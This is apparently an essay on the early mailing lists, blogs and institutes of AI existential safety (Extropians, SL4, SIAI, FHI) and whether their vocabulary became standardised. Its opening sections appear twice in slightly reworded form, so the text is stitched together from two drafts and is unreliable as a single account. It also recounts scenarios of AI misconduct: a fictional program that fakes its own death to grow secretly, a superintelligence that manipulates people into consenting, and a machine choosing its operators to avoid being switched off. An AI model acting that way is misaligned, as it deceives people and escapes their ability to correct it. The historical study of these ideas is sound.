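# Early online communities and research centres for AI existential safety, and how their vocabulary was standardised

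## The claim about the early communities, and the background to it

AI existential safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or comparably severe harm. Companies, universities and governments now employ people to do it. In the 2000s, most of the discussion took place on a handful of mailing lists and blogs and in a few small institutes. The two main institutes were the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Several terms that researchers still use, including "existential risk", originated with those people in that period.

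Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, divide the history of the field into three eras. The first, which lasted until about 2000, was one of speculation. In the second, which ended with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, writers modelled advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value, and asked what such an agent would do in the real world. The third, which they treat as ongoing, brought money, many more researchers and experiments on actual systems. They write that online communities and research centres formed during the second era and hosted much of the discussion, and they add: "This also led to a more standardised nomenclature."

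The claim is that one sentence, which has no footnote and no count. The chapter then moves on to the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, where it introduces plenty of terms: "Friendly AI" for an AI designed to be benevolent to humanity, "perverse instantiation" for a machine that does its task in an unforeseen and harmful way, and the "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. These terms show that a vocabulary existed, but not that people had settled on it or that they had been less settled before. The second-era section names both institutes but no mailing list, blog or forum, so it leaves out the communities that supposedly did the standardising. On the material in the chapter, two prolific authors and one successful book would explain the vocabulary about as well as those communities do.

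Some of the chapter's own examples are evidence against standardisation. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described "drives", such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, that would emerge in almost any goal-seeking system. Bostrom took up the idea in 2012 as "instrumental convergence", so one idea had two names within a single era. Burden and colleagues also report that researchers in the third era came to regard "superintelligence" and "human-level machine intelligence" as vague, and shifted towards "transformative AI", which describes effects on the world rather than how clever the machine is. If the old terms had been standardised, the next cohort was still dissatisfied with them.

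### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part of the definition includes a civilisation that collapses and can never recover, and one that survives but stalls permanently. Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks*, and Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date existential risk research as a unified field from that paper. Before then, scientists had worried about nuclear winter and asteroids for decades, but mostly one danger at a time.

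Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Beard and Torres say that a transhumanist community formed in the late 1980s and the 1990s, helped by the internet. The singularitarians, a particularly hopeful branch, thought that machines smarter than people were possible and desirable, and that people should help create them. The study of human extinction grew up among transhumanists. The technologies they hoped for were largely the ones that could kill everybody, and someone who expects a magnificent future has a strong reason to care about losing it.

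A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone might build it. Earlier writers had other names for much the same thing. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge mostly wrote of "superhuman intelligence", though he also used "superintelligence" in passing. The young Yudkowsky wrote of "transhuman AI".

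The intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design ever more capable machines. The classic argument for it comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might be slow or stop. Much of the later debate was about a "hard takeoff", a very fast move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Good opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and added only the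 condition that it be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

"Singularity" is the messiest of these words. It generally means a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or strange to predict. A colleague recalled the mathematician John von Neumann using it in the 1950s for the point that ever-accelerating progress seemed to be approaching. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) changed its meaning. Von Neumann apparently had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. AI was only one of four possible routes to it; the others were computer networks "waking up", people merging closely with their computers, and biologists improving the human brain. Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030 and listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result, though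 perhaps not the scariest.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil later gave an optimistic account of the Singularity and predicted it for 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both of them at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. SIAI's founders chose the word "Singularity" for the name of their institute.

### Ideas that were older than their names

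How much the communities of the 2000s added depends on which ideas already existed. Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running SIAI, looked for precursors in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2012). He listed ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk from 1863 to 1993 and attached current terms to many of them.

Muehlhauser's entry for 1947 is Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots ordered to guard people from harm meddle in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. He labels this "perverse instantiation". His entry for 1959 is an earlier report by Good, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could be set to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, followed by Utopia or extermination. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give the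 machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good had therefore described the idea six years before the phrase "intelligence explosion" appeared, along with a rough version of what Yudkowsky would call Friendly AI.

The entry for 1966 includes Cecil Maxwell Cade, who argued that nations would have to hand their decisions to machines or submit to nations that had done so, until a single authority ruled the Earth. Bostrom later called such an authority a "singleton". In 1970 Good responded to the suggestion that one could simply switch the machine off. He thought the machine might recommend its own operators and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. In 2015 a technical paper by Nate Soares and colleagues analysed the off-switch problem using utility functions, under the new name "corrigibility". In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a program that spreads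 through computer networks learns to protect itself, gathers resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser found both "convergent instrumental subgoals" and the "treacherous turn" in the novel.

This is good evidence that much of the later work consisted of naming. But I don't think a novel about one program that wants to survive is enough to support the general claim behind the labels, that agents with very different goals would all want to survive.

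## The claim about the early communities, and the background to it

AI existential safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or comparable harm. Companies, universities and governments now employ people to do this work, but in the 2000s most of the discussion took place on a handful of mailing lists and blogs and in a few small institutes. The two main institutes were the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Several terms that researchers still use, including "existential risk", come from these early discussions.

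Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, divide the history of the field into three eras. The first, until about 2000, was a period of speculation. In the second, which ended with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, writers began to model advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value, and to ask what such an agent would do in the real world. In the third, the field gained funding, many more researchers and experiments on actual systems. Burden and colleagues write that online communities and research centres formed during the second era and hosted much of the discussion. They add, "This also led to a more standardised nomenclature."

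The claim takes up only that one sentence, with no footnote or count, before the chapter moves on to the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. That discussion includes many terms, such as "Friendly AI" for an advanced AI designed to be benevolent to humanity, "perverse instantiation" for a machine that does its task in an unforeseen and harmful way, and the "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. These terms show that a vocabulary existed, but not that people had settled on it or that earlier writers had agreed less. The pages on the second era name both institutes but no mailing list, blog or forum, so they leave out the online communities that supposedly standardised the vocabulary. On this evidence, the influence of two prolific authors and one successful book would explain the vocabulary about as well.

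Some of the examples even suggest the opposite. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described "drives", such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, that would emerge in almost any goal-seeking system. Bostrom took up the idea in 2012 as "instrumental convergence", so it had two names within a single era. Burden and colleagues also report that researchers in the third era came to regard "superintelligence" and "human-level machine intelligence" as vague, and shifted towards "transformative AI", which describes a system's effects on the world rather than how clever it is.

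### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition includes a civilisation that collapses and can never recover, and one that survives but permanently stops progressing. Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks*, and Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date existential risk research as a unified field from that paper. Scientists had worried about nuclear winter and asteroids for decades, but had mostly considered each danger separately.

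Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. According to Beard and Torres, a transhumanist community formed in the late 1980s and the 1990s, with the help of the internet. The study of human extinction grew up among transhumanists because the technologies they hoped for were largely the ones that could kill everybody, and because people who expect a magnificent future have a strong reason to care about losing it.

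A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Earlier writers used other names for much the same thing. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", and the young Yudkowsky wrote of "transhuman AI". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge mostly wrote of "superhuman intelligence", though he also used "superintelligence" in passing.

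The intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design ever more capable machines. The classic argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might slow or stop. Later writers argued at length over a "hard takeoff", a very fast move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

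"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of these words. In general it means a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or strange to predict. A colleague recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann used it in the 1950s for a point that ever-accelerating progress seemed to be approaching. Von Neumann apparently had normal progress in mind, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made the creation of superhuman intellect essential to the term. Vinge thought this intellect could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people merging closely with their computers, or from biologists improving the human brain. He expected the event between 2005 and 2030 and listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result, though he thought it might not be the scariest.

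The inventor Ray Kurzweil later presented the Singularity optimistically and predicted that it would come in 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both writers at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. SIAI's founders used the word "Singularity" in their institute's name.

### Ideas that were older than their names

Luke Muehlhauser was running SIAI when he posted *AI Risk & Opportunity* on the forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2012). He listed ideas from 1863 to 1993 about AI as a catastrophic risk and attached current terms to many of them.

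The 1947 entry is Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots ordered to protect people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist. Muehlhauser labels this "perverse instantiation". The 1959 entry is an earlier report by Good, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could put it to work on a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, leading to Utopia or extermination, and the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good had therefore described the idea six years before the phrase "intelligence explosion" appeared, and had roughly stated the aim behind Friendly AI.

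The entry for 1966 includes Cecil Maxwell Cade, who argued that nations would have to hand their decisions to machines or submit to nations that had done so, until a single authority ruled the Earth. Bostrom later called such an authority a "singleton". In 1970 Good responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off. He thought the machine might recommend its own operators and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. In 2015 a technical paper by Nate Soares and colleagues treated the off-switch problem in terms of utility functions, under the name "corrigibility". In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a program that spreads through computer networks learns to protect itself, gathers resources, and fakes its own death to grow in secret. Muehlhauser found both "convergent instrumental subgoals" and the "treacherous turn" in the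 novel.

This is good evidence that much of the later work consisted of naming existing ideas. But the labels make the old texts seem somewhat more insightful than they were. A novel about one program that wants to survive doesn't make the general claim that agents with very different goals would all want to survive, which is the part that needed an argument.

Muehlhauser's post itself takes "perverse instantiation" and "treacherous turn" from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had not yet been published. The terms were evidently already moving between the two institutes, but one post by an institute's director doesn't show how many forum members used them.

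### The order of events

Most of the dates below come from the online *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Lists, blogs and institutes | Texts and meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | The Extropians list, a transhumanist mailing list, starts | |
| 1993 | | Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* |
| 1998 | | Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky starts the SL4 mailing list; SIAI opens (July) | |
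| 2001 | | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* (June) |
| 2002 | | Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (March) |
| 2004 | | Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, on which values to give an AI |
| 2005 | FHI opens at Oxford | |
| 2006 | The economist Robin Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias (November) | |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate how fast AI would take off | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*; the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* |
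| 2009 | LessWrong opens (February) | |
| 2012 | | Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* |
| 2013 | SIAI becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opens | |
| 2014 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, opens | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | OpenAI opens (December) | Puerto Rico conference on AI safety (January) |
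| 2016 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley (August) | Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June) |

Historians of the field have got such dates wrong. Burden and colleagues date SIAI's change of name to 2012, and Beard and Torres say Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2005, five years after he did.

The sources also divide the period differently. The *Timeline of AI safety* ends the early phase in 2012, when the field began to separate from transhumanism. Beard and Torres, who cover all existential risks and not only AI, see three overlapping "waves": a transhumanist one, one tied to the effective altruism movement after 2009, and one that draws on fields such as disaster studies. They distinguish the waves partly by how people defined the key terms. This complicates the claim that the vocabulary was standardised, because if definitions changed from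 wave to wave, it may have been uniform within a wave at most.

### What "standardised" could mean

Whether the claim by Burden and colleagues is true depends on the criteria for a standard vocabulary. There are at least three, and the later sections test the claim against them.

1. One word for one concept. Did people stop using rival names for the same idea, and stop using one name for several ideas?
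2. One agreed definition. When two people used the word, would they have explained it in the same way?
3. Use beyond the group that coined it. Did researchers with no tie to the lists or the institutes take the word up?

The term "existential risk" caught on, and by 2013 a Cambridge centre had it in its name, but its definition is less settled. Beard and Torres call Bostrom's 2002 wording perhaps the most canonical, but Torres (2015) points out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that Bostrom defined the term in a couple of ways within that same paper. In a later article for the journal *Global Policy*, Bostrom described existential risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". The *Existential risk* entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, quotes the 2002 definition but first defines the term as a risk of "astronomically large negative consequences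 for humanity".

The forum's wording and Bostrom's usually cover the same disasters, but not always. A future in which civilisation achieves everything it could, but causes vast suffering in doing so, might fit the forum's wording and not Bostrom's. This looseness would hardly matter in a conversation between friends, but it could make a survey unreliable.

Even if the vocabulary did become more uniform, the claim that the communities "led" this change needs separate evidence, such as a mailing-list member correcting another's usage or a wiki page settling a dispute over a term. A term that was already defined in a book, and spread because people read the book, would not show that the communities led the change.

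### The kinds of evidence

Mailing-list archives are the closest thing to a record of how people talked, and every message is dated, but the Extropians list was private in its early years. Institutes' mission statements, tax filings and annual reports show when an organisation publicly adopted or dropped a word, though the institutes also had to please donors. Forum posts and wiki entries preserve definitions and sometimes the arguments about them. The founding texts give the definitions their authors wanted others to use, and dated drafts, where they survive, show an author replacing one term with another.

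Interviews and recollections provide motives, which documents rarely do, but they are affected by hindsight. So is Muehlhauser's timeline, because he knew in 2012 which ideas had prevailed. Surveys of researchers can test whether people share a definition, but they came late. Publication counts are relevant to the third test and are the closest thing to a measurement. However, they are based on matching words, regardless of meaning, and a paper that contains the word "alignment" may be about DNA sequences.

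## The mailing lists, from their archives and members' recollections

Much of the early discussion of superintelligent machines took place on email lists. Many lists keep their messages on a website, so a good part of the discussion survives with names and dates. The three most important lists are the Extropians list, which started in 1991, the Singularitarians list, which Yudkowsky opened in April 1999, and SL4, also his. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates SL4's first message to 6 February 2000.

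### From the Extropians to SL4

The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group that two graduate students had started with no money, ran the Extropians list. AI was a small part of its discussions. The archive index for August 2000 covers 1,633 messages, on subjects including cryonics, gun laws, genetically modified wheat, the safety of soy and Stephen King's attempt to sell a novel over the internet. Only about a dozen of the several hundred subject lines concern AI or the Singularity. One of those, "singularitarianistically oriented persons note", suggests that someone was already making fun of the vocabulary.

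Yudkowsky announced a narrower mailing list in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999). He said people kept complaining that the Extropians list had too little discussion of what to do now, no members with the resources to do anything, and too many bad posts. The new list was for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible" and needed investors, web space or collaborators.

He vetted every applicant. He asked for a proposed first post, a reason he should beg the person to join, or details such as how long they had known about the Singularity and who could vouch for them. He admitted that the standards weren't fair. He thought the movement had more brains than money, so he was ready to let in almost any millionaire with a vague interest, while poor enthusiasts had to be clever, polite and practical.

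Members were not to debate ethics, philosophy or whether a given future was desirable in principle, and Yudkowsky referred anyone who wanted to do so back to the Extropians. A subscriber who wondered whether the Singularity might kill everybody had no obvious place to raise the question.

The rules also tried to organise how people talked. Members could tag their subject lines, for example with MEME for popularising the Singularity or RATN for pointing out an error in someone's reasoning, naming the fallacy if possible. They could use VOTE to poll the list, and with at least 80% support they could announce that "Singularitarians" held some view. The charter had no such procedure for agreeing on the meanings of words, and Yudkowsky wrote that running the list gave him no authority to decide who was a Singularitarian.

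SL4 followed ten months later on the same hosting service and took up the big questions that the Singularitarians list had excluded. Not all the early messages were at that level. Five weeks in, a subscriber posted a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies could cause "something like extinction". Greg A (2000), the chief executive of Fact Technologies, replied that his firm's products could help humanity extend its control of the universe through "social automation". His working example was a voicemail service about as competent as a high-school intern. AI safety researchers do not use the term "social automation" today. Most terms coined on the lists presumably also failed to catch on, and a history that starts from the surviving terms will miss them.

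### Shock levels

SL4 took its name from a scale Yudkowsky had invented, which ranks future technologies by how startling they are. A person's "shock level" is the highest level they can contemplate calmly. Someone at level 2, for example, can think about exploring the galaxy without alarm. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, passed the scale on to its readers and told them to look for the level they could face with "calm acceptance". It also suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale, and that the ideas at level 4 might need friendlier wording for newcomers.

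In October 2000 Alex Bokov suggested on the Extropians list that New Agers and Extropians both score high on the shock level scale, but that New Agers lack critical thinking. Yudkowsky (2000) disagreed, saying that the scale measured what no longer shocked a person, and that New Agers would score about minus three because pyramids could still impress them. He conceded that almost everyone was using shock levels to describe what fascinates people. "I generally accept the sovereignty of the audience on that sort of thing", he wrote, adding that he should probably revise his document one of these days.

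The slip was large, because the two meanings placed the same New Ager near the top of the scale and below the bottom of it. Conditions for keeping the term fixed were also about as good as possible. Its author had written down the definition, read the list and corrected people, but he still gave way.

### Would AI be safe by default?

A long thread on the Extropians list, "Why would AI want to be friendly?", ran from 5 September 2000 into October. It shows how people argued about AI before they had agreed on a vocabulary.

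A subscriber who posted as Zero Powers started the discussion. Zero Powers did not expect AI to be malignant, but saw no reason why a vastly superior mind would care about people's problems, and thought it might feel exploited if they asked for help. Yudkowsky answered that a human would feel this way because evolution had given people a sense of exploitation, and that nobody could use human intuitions about goals to predict a superintelligence. If all ultimate goals were arbitrary, he wrote, a superintelligence should do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do".

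Michael Lorrey expected AIs to behave well for economic reasons. He thought an AI would see that it owed its existence to people and still needed them, learn how markets work, and solve human problems in exchange for processing power and independence. If one turned out to be a psychopath, oversight systems could destroy it. Yudkowsky objected that Lorrey had not explained where the wish for independence would come from, and that only something more intelligent than the AI could oversee it. He said such decisions had to be made while the AI was still a "seed AI", his term for an early system that goes on to improve itself. He rejected even the word "control", because it suggested a mind already full of conflicting desires. He added that people working in this area had to get it right the first time rather than do research.

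Zero Powers asked who had ever got anything right the first time. Yudkowsky admitted that zero errors was improbable, although he mentioned a large program of his own that had run without problems. He said that zero unrecoverable errors "should be doable".

Jon Reeves, who mostly read the list without posting, asked, conversely, why an AI would bother to kill or enslave several billion people when doing so would take a lot of time and energy. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would have no motive to harm anyone, but might see no particular difference between people and other matter and "use us for spare parts". He said it would have the goal of being friendly to humans if its programmers had given it that goal.

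Within three days, Yudkowsky had described an AI that obeys people because it has nothing better to do and an AI that takes them apart. These descriptions are consistent if an AI's behaviour depends entirely on what its programmers build, which seems to be what he meant. But he did not yet hold the firm view that AI is dangerous by default. He also told Zero Powers that if an objective morality existed, a superintelligence would discard its programmers' suggestions, and did not treat this as a problem.

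Eugene Leitl, the pessimist in the thread, argued from natural selection. Leitl wrote that the first AI loose on the network would fill it with mutated copies of itself faster than anyone could add computers, and that the copies would then have to compete for space. Humans would have no chance in this competition, Leitl argued, because they use time, space and energy so inefficiently. An AI would gain nothing from dealing with a human except the atoms in the human's body.

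J. R. Molloy was more hopeful, thinking that AIs would love people for making them happy, and worried more about the "control freaks" who might outlaw AI. Samantha Atkins tried to be hopeful too, and considered whether a godlike AI might value people because they are conscious or because they created it, but answered each reason with "Go tell it to the chimps." That left the hope that great intelligence naturally leads to compassion, and Atkins admitted that nobody had worked out why it would.

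### What "friendly" meant

On 29 September a newcomer, Andrew Lias, asked what everyone meant by "friendly". He gave the example of an AI whose goals were to preserve humanity and maximise its happiness, which might rewire people's brains so that they were deliriously happy all the time. Lias called this a science-fiction cliché, but suspected that any definition would have consequences that people were not clever enough to foresee.

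An hour later Yudkowsky replied with only a quotation "from a work in progress", in which "Friendly" had a capital F. According to the quotation, Friendly behaviour avoids destroying or modifying any sentient being without that being's permission, and includes trying to fulfil legitimate requests after checking for unintended consequences. An AI that behaved this way would be at least a partial engineering success.

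Emlyn tested the definition with a short story narrated by a bored superintelligence that wants the planet's matter for a bigger brain. It isn't allowed to alter people's minds without their permission, so it looks for a way to make them agree. It decides that uploaded people aren't really human and uses them to test marketing campaigns. Then it sabotages industry around the world to make the Earth's surface unlivable, and opens shops where people can sign up for life in virtual reality. At almost every step, it can argue that it is serving people's wishes.

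An unsigned reply objected more directly that "friendly" was too loose a concept for an AI to rigorously derive subgoals from, and that people would disagree about what a friendly AI should do. Its writer did not believe in an absolute morality, and thought that capitalising the word brought that idea back. Molloy thought everyone had their own idea of what "friendly" meant. Leitl had already offered a rival definition from game theory, in which "friendliness" is the cooperation that emerges among agents who meet repeatedly, recognise each other and benefit from their dealings.

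So in one month on one list, the word could mean affection, mutually profitable cooperation, or an engineering standard that its author was still writing. Zero Powers suspected that the two sides were misunderstanding each other's terms. The meaning of "singularity" was similarly unsettled. When Clint O'Dell asked in August 1999 what people meant by "surviving singularity", Leitl described great turmoil that "monkeys" might not survive. Yudkowsky (1999) began his reply with "Untrue" and said that it would all be over before anyone had time to panic.

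Around 2000, the people most interested in AI existential safety used its main words in openly different ways. This supports the claim that the vocabulary became more standardised, because it provides the starting point that Burden and colleagues left out.

The thread also shows the list's limits as a place to settle questions. Barbara Lamar twice raised a paper on cooperative coevolution, in which several populations of programs evolve together, and got no response either time. Leitl, who admitted to not having read the paper, said that Yudkowsky rarely responded to technical points, which made the interaction "a rather sad parody of discussion", and that the list's resident AI researchers were too clever to read papers.

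### How words spread on a list

Subscribers usually replied to a message by copying lines from it and writing underneath. Emlyn's story went out with Lias's question and Yudkowsky's definition at the top, so anyone who had missed them could read them in the original wording. Quoting preserves a definition's wording better than conversation does, but it also makes word counts from the archives unreliable, since one sentence about Friendly AI can appear in many messages.

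People learned the terms from reading. Lias used "SI", the list's abbreviation for a superintelligence, in a first message without explaining it. Yudkowsky used "supergoals", meaning goals that an AI pursues for their own sake, in his first answer. By the second day of the thread, Zero Powers was asking whether friendliness was a supergoal or a "subgoal" that serves some other goal.

The best example of one person adopting another's wording comes from a subscriber who signed as xgl. On 5 September xgl defended Yudkowsky's design on the basis of his "various writings", and said that if such a mind did anything at all, it would do so because the action was objectively right. Christian Weisgerber pointed out that this assumed objective ethics existed. On 8 September, after reading Yudkowsky's recent posts, xgl revised the claim to say that the mind would act because the action was right, "or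 because it had nothing better to do". Yudkowsky had used nearly the same words three days earlier. xgl's preferred name for the AI, "transcendent mind", did not catch on.

In this case one prolific author influenced his readers, who had some influence in return. In April 2001 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, his long definition of the term, for the community to comment on before the official launch. He asked people to check its indexed FAQ before commenting, because he had already heard quite a few of the questions. Evidently some of the newcomers' questions on the lists had gone into the text that was meant to fix the term's meaning.

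On SL4 Yudkowsky could also decide what counted as basic. In February 2002 he invited the Extropians to SL4's first chat on IRC, an early group chat system, using a server that the Extropy Institute had lent. Yudkowsky (2002) explained that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and that it usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Such a rule should push people to learn the existing terms before they speak. It may not have worked well, because a former subscriber later named repetition and a lack of moderation among SL4's main problems.

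### One word, several disputes

The best evidence from SL4 for a shared term comes from Ben Goertzel, who disagreed with Yudkowsky and ran AI projects of his own, first Webmind and then Novamente. In October 2000 the two were trading comments on Friendly AI on the list. Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel expected an AI whose intelligence would increase slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that "very-rapid-transcendence", yet another name for a hard takeoff, was more likely, or at least worth designing for.

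By March 2002 Goertzel had adopted the capital F. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) posted a draft book section in which Novamente would have a goal called MaximizeFriendliness. The draft credits the concept to *Creating Friendly AI* and fairly sets out Yudkowsky's argument that an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will probably stay Friendly, because it will modify itself to be more Friendly.

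Goertzel doubted the last step. If the AI made a small error when modifying itself and became slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, its next modification would aim at a slightly wrong target, and the errors might accumulate. Adding a second goal of never letting the concept change might not prevent this. In Novamente, a concept gets its meaning from its links to all the other concepts, so any large modification might change what Friendliness means even if the part of the program that represents it stays the same. Goertzel thought the only remedy might be constant contact with Friendly humans, because people tend to keep the same definitions as those they often talk to.

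That last remark could plausibly apply to mailing lists too, though "shock levels" is a counterexample. In Goertzel's case, the two men used the same word, with the same spelling and source. Sharing a standard term let them find their point of disagreement, which was whether the thing it named could last.

In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, posted *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) to SL4 and a second list on artificial general intelligence. He argued that the institute had failed to see the importance of the political process in creating safe AI. Yudkowsky (2003) replied the same night. By Hibbard's account in *SIAI critique*, Goertzel suggested that the real difference was how quickly each side expected the Singularity to develop, and the institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation. Hibbard thought most SL4 members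 wanted no regulation of AI at all, and he accused the institute of contempt for democracy. Because the quarrel was over who should make the decisions, a shared vocabulary did not help much.

They were still arguing in June 2006, when Yudkowsky asked for comments on two draft papers. One criticised Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build machines that value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard for having published the idea. The reply went to SL4, the Extropians' successor list, a general transhumanist list and the AGI list. The four audiences evidently overlapped a good deal, so they did not settle on the same words independently.

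Members also used SL4 to report on the AI-box experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to let it out.

List members communicated less well with established AI researchers. In 2000, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, attended Yudkowsky's talk on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's message about the encounter gives only his side. He reported Minsky as saying that an AI with the task of solving the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe everyone out to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky considered this an elementary stage of thinking, "subgoal-stomping-on-a-supergoal", and said he had written Minsky off unless something new came up. Minsky's example is close to what Bostrom later called instrumental convergence, so readers of the lists might have been expected to welcome it.

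The next day, in an exchange with Yudkowsky, the writer Damien Broderick predicted that mainstream researchers would find the whole idea premature, as if the designers of horse-drawn carriages were fitting windscreens for breaking the sound barrier. Broderick did not share that view.

### The end of SL4, and the surviving archives

SL4 faded while blogs took over its subject. In February 2009, the month LessWrong opened, Aleksei Riikonen posted a question about the new "Singularity University" and pasted in a story from the *Financial Times*. The newspaper described the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress and credited Kurzweil with popularising the term. Nine years after SL4 began, the newspaper's definition was closer to von Neumann's than to the list's.

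In March 2011 a member proposed that the administrators formally close SL4, and got a mixed and muted response. The member followed up to say that only spam had arrived in the meantime, gave figures putting LessWrong at about a thousand times SL4's activity, and then unsubscribed. The list doesn't seem to have had a clear last day.

In response to the proposal, some people said they didn't mind if posting stopped but wanted the archive to stay online, because they still linked to individual messages in current debates. One member estimated that the domain name alone cost at least $8 a year and that the site would be gone by 2030 at the latest. Wei Dai, who had been on both lists, offered to move everything to Google Groups, but his own copy went back only to 2002. He had asked Yudkowsky for the original files a few years earlier and received no reply. A copy of the messages from July 2013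 is now on Dai's website.

In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom told Yudkowsky that the Extropians list had originally been only for paying members, who were not allowed to copy posts to anyone else, and that nobody had archived its early posts. Yudkowsky (1999) replied, largely in capitals, that the list had thrown away five years of posts by some of the most intelligent people on the planet, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Two months earlier he had told the members of his own Singularitarians list to treat every post as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it "public", and not to quote it or discuss its ideas with friends.

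The surviving messages are now much easier to search. The post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduced a website with about 130,000 messages written by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. After a former subscriber pointed out the archive of the successor list, the collection grew to about 256,000 messages spanning twenty years. There is a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. The site has a glossary because readers no longer understand much of the old jargon. Its topic tags depend on keywords, so a search by tag may miss messages that describe an idea in other words.

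Some message dates are also wrong. The index for August 2000 contains messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computers had the wrong time. A historian looking for a term's first use should compare the message's date with those of the messages around it.

The archives also overrepresent people who liked to post. The 2,000 authors wrote an average of 65 messages each, and people like Yudkowsky and Leitl wrote several in a single thread. Reeves appears in the friendliness thread only because he briefly stopped lurking. Someone who read every message, learned the vocabulary and took it to a university or a company, but never posted, would not appear in the archives.

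### What members remember

One member who joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s wrote an account of this history more than twenty years later. According to this account, Yudkowsky argued that people can't think clearly about technology too many shock levels above what they already know, and started SL4 as an offshoot for the most shocking topics. Its main question was whether advanced AI would be safe or dangerous by default. After a couple of years SL4 became less active and people moved to IRC, which the member recalls as fun and hugely time-consuming. Yudkowsky eventually stopped coming, and the channel died as well.

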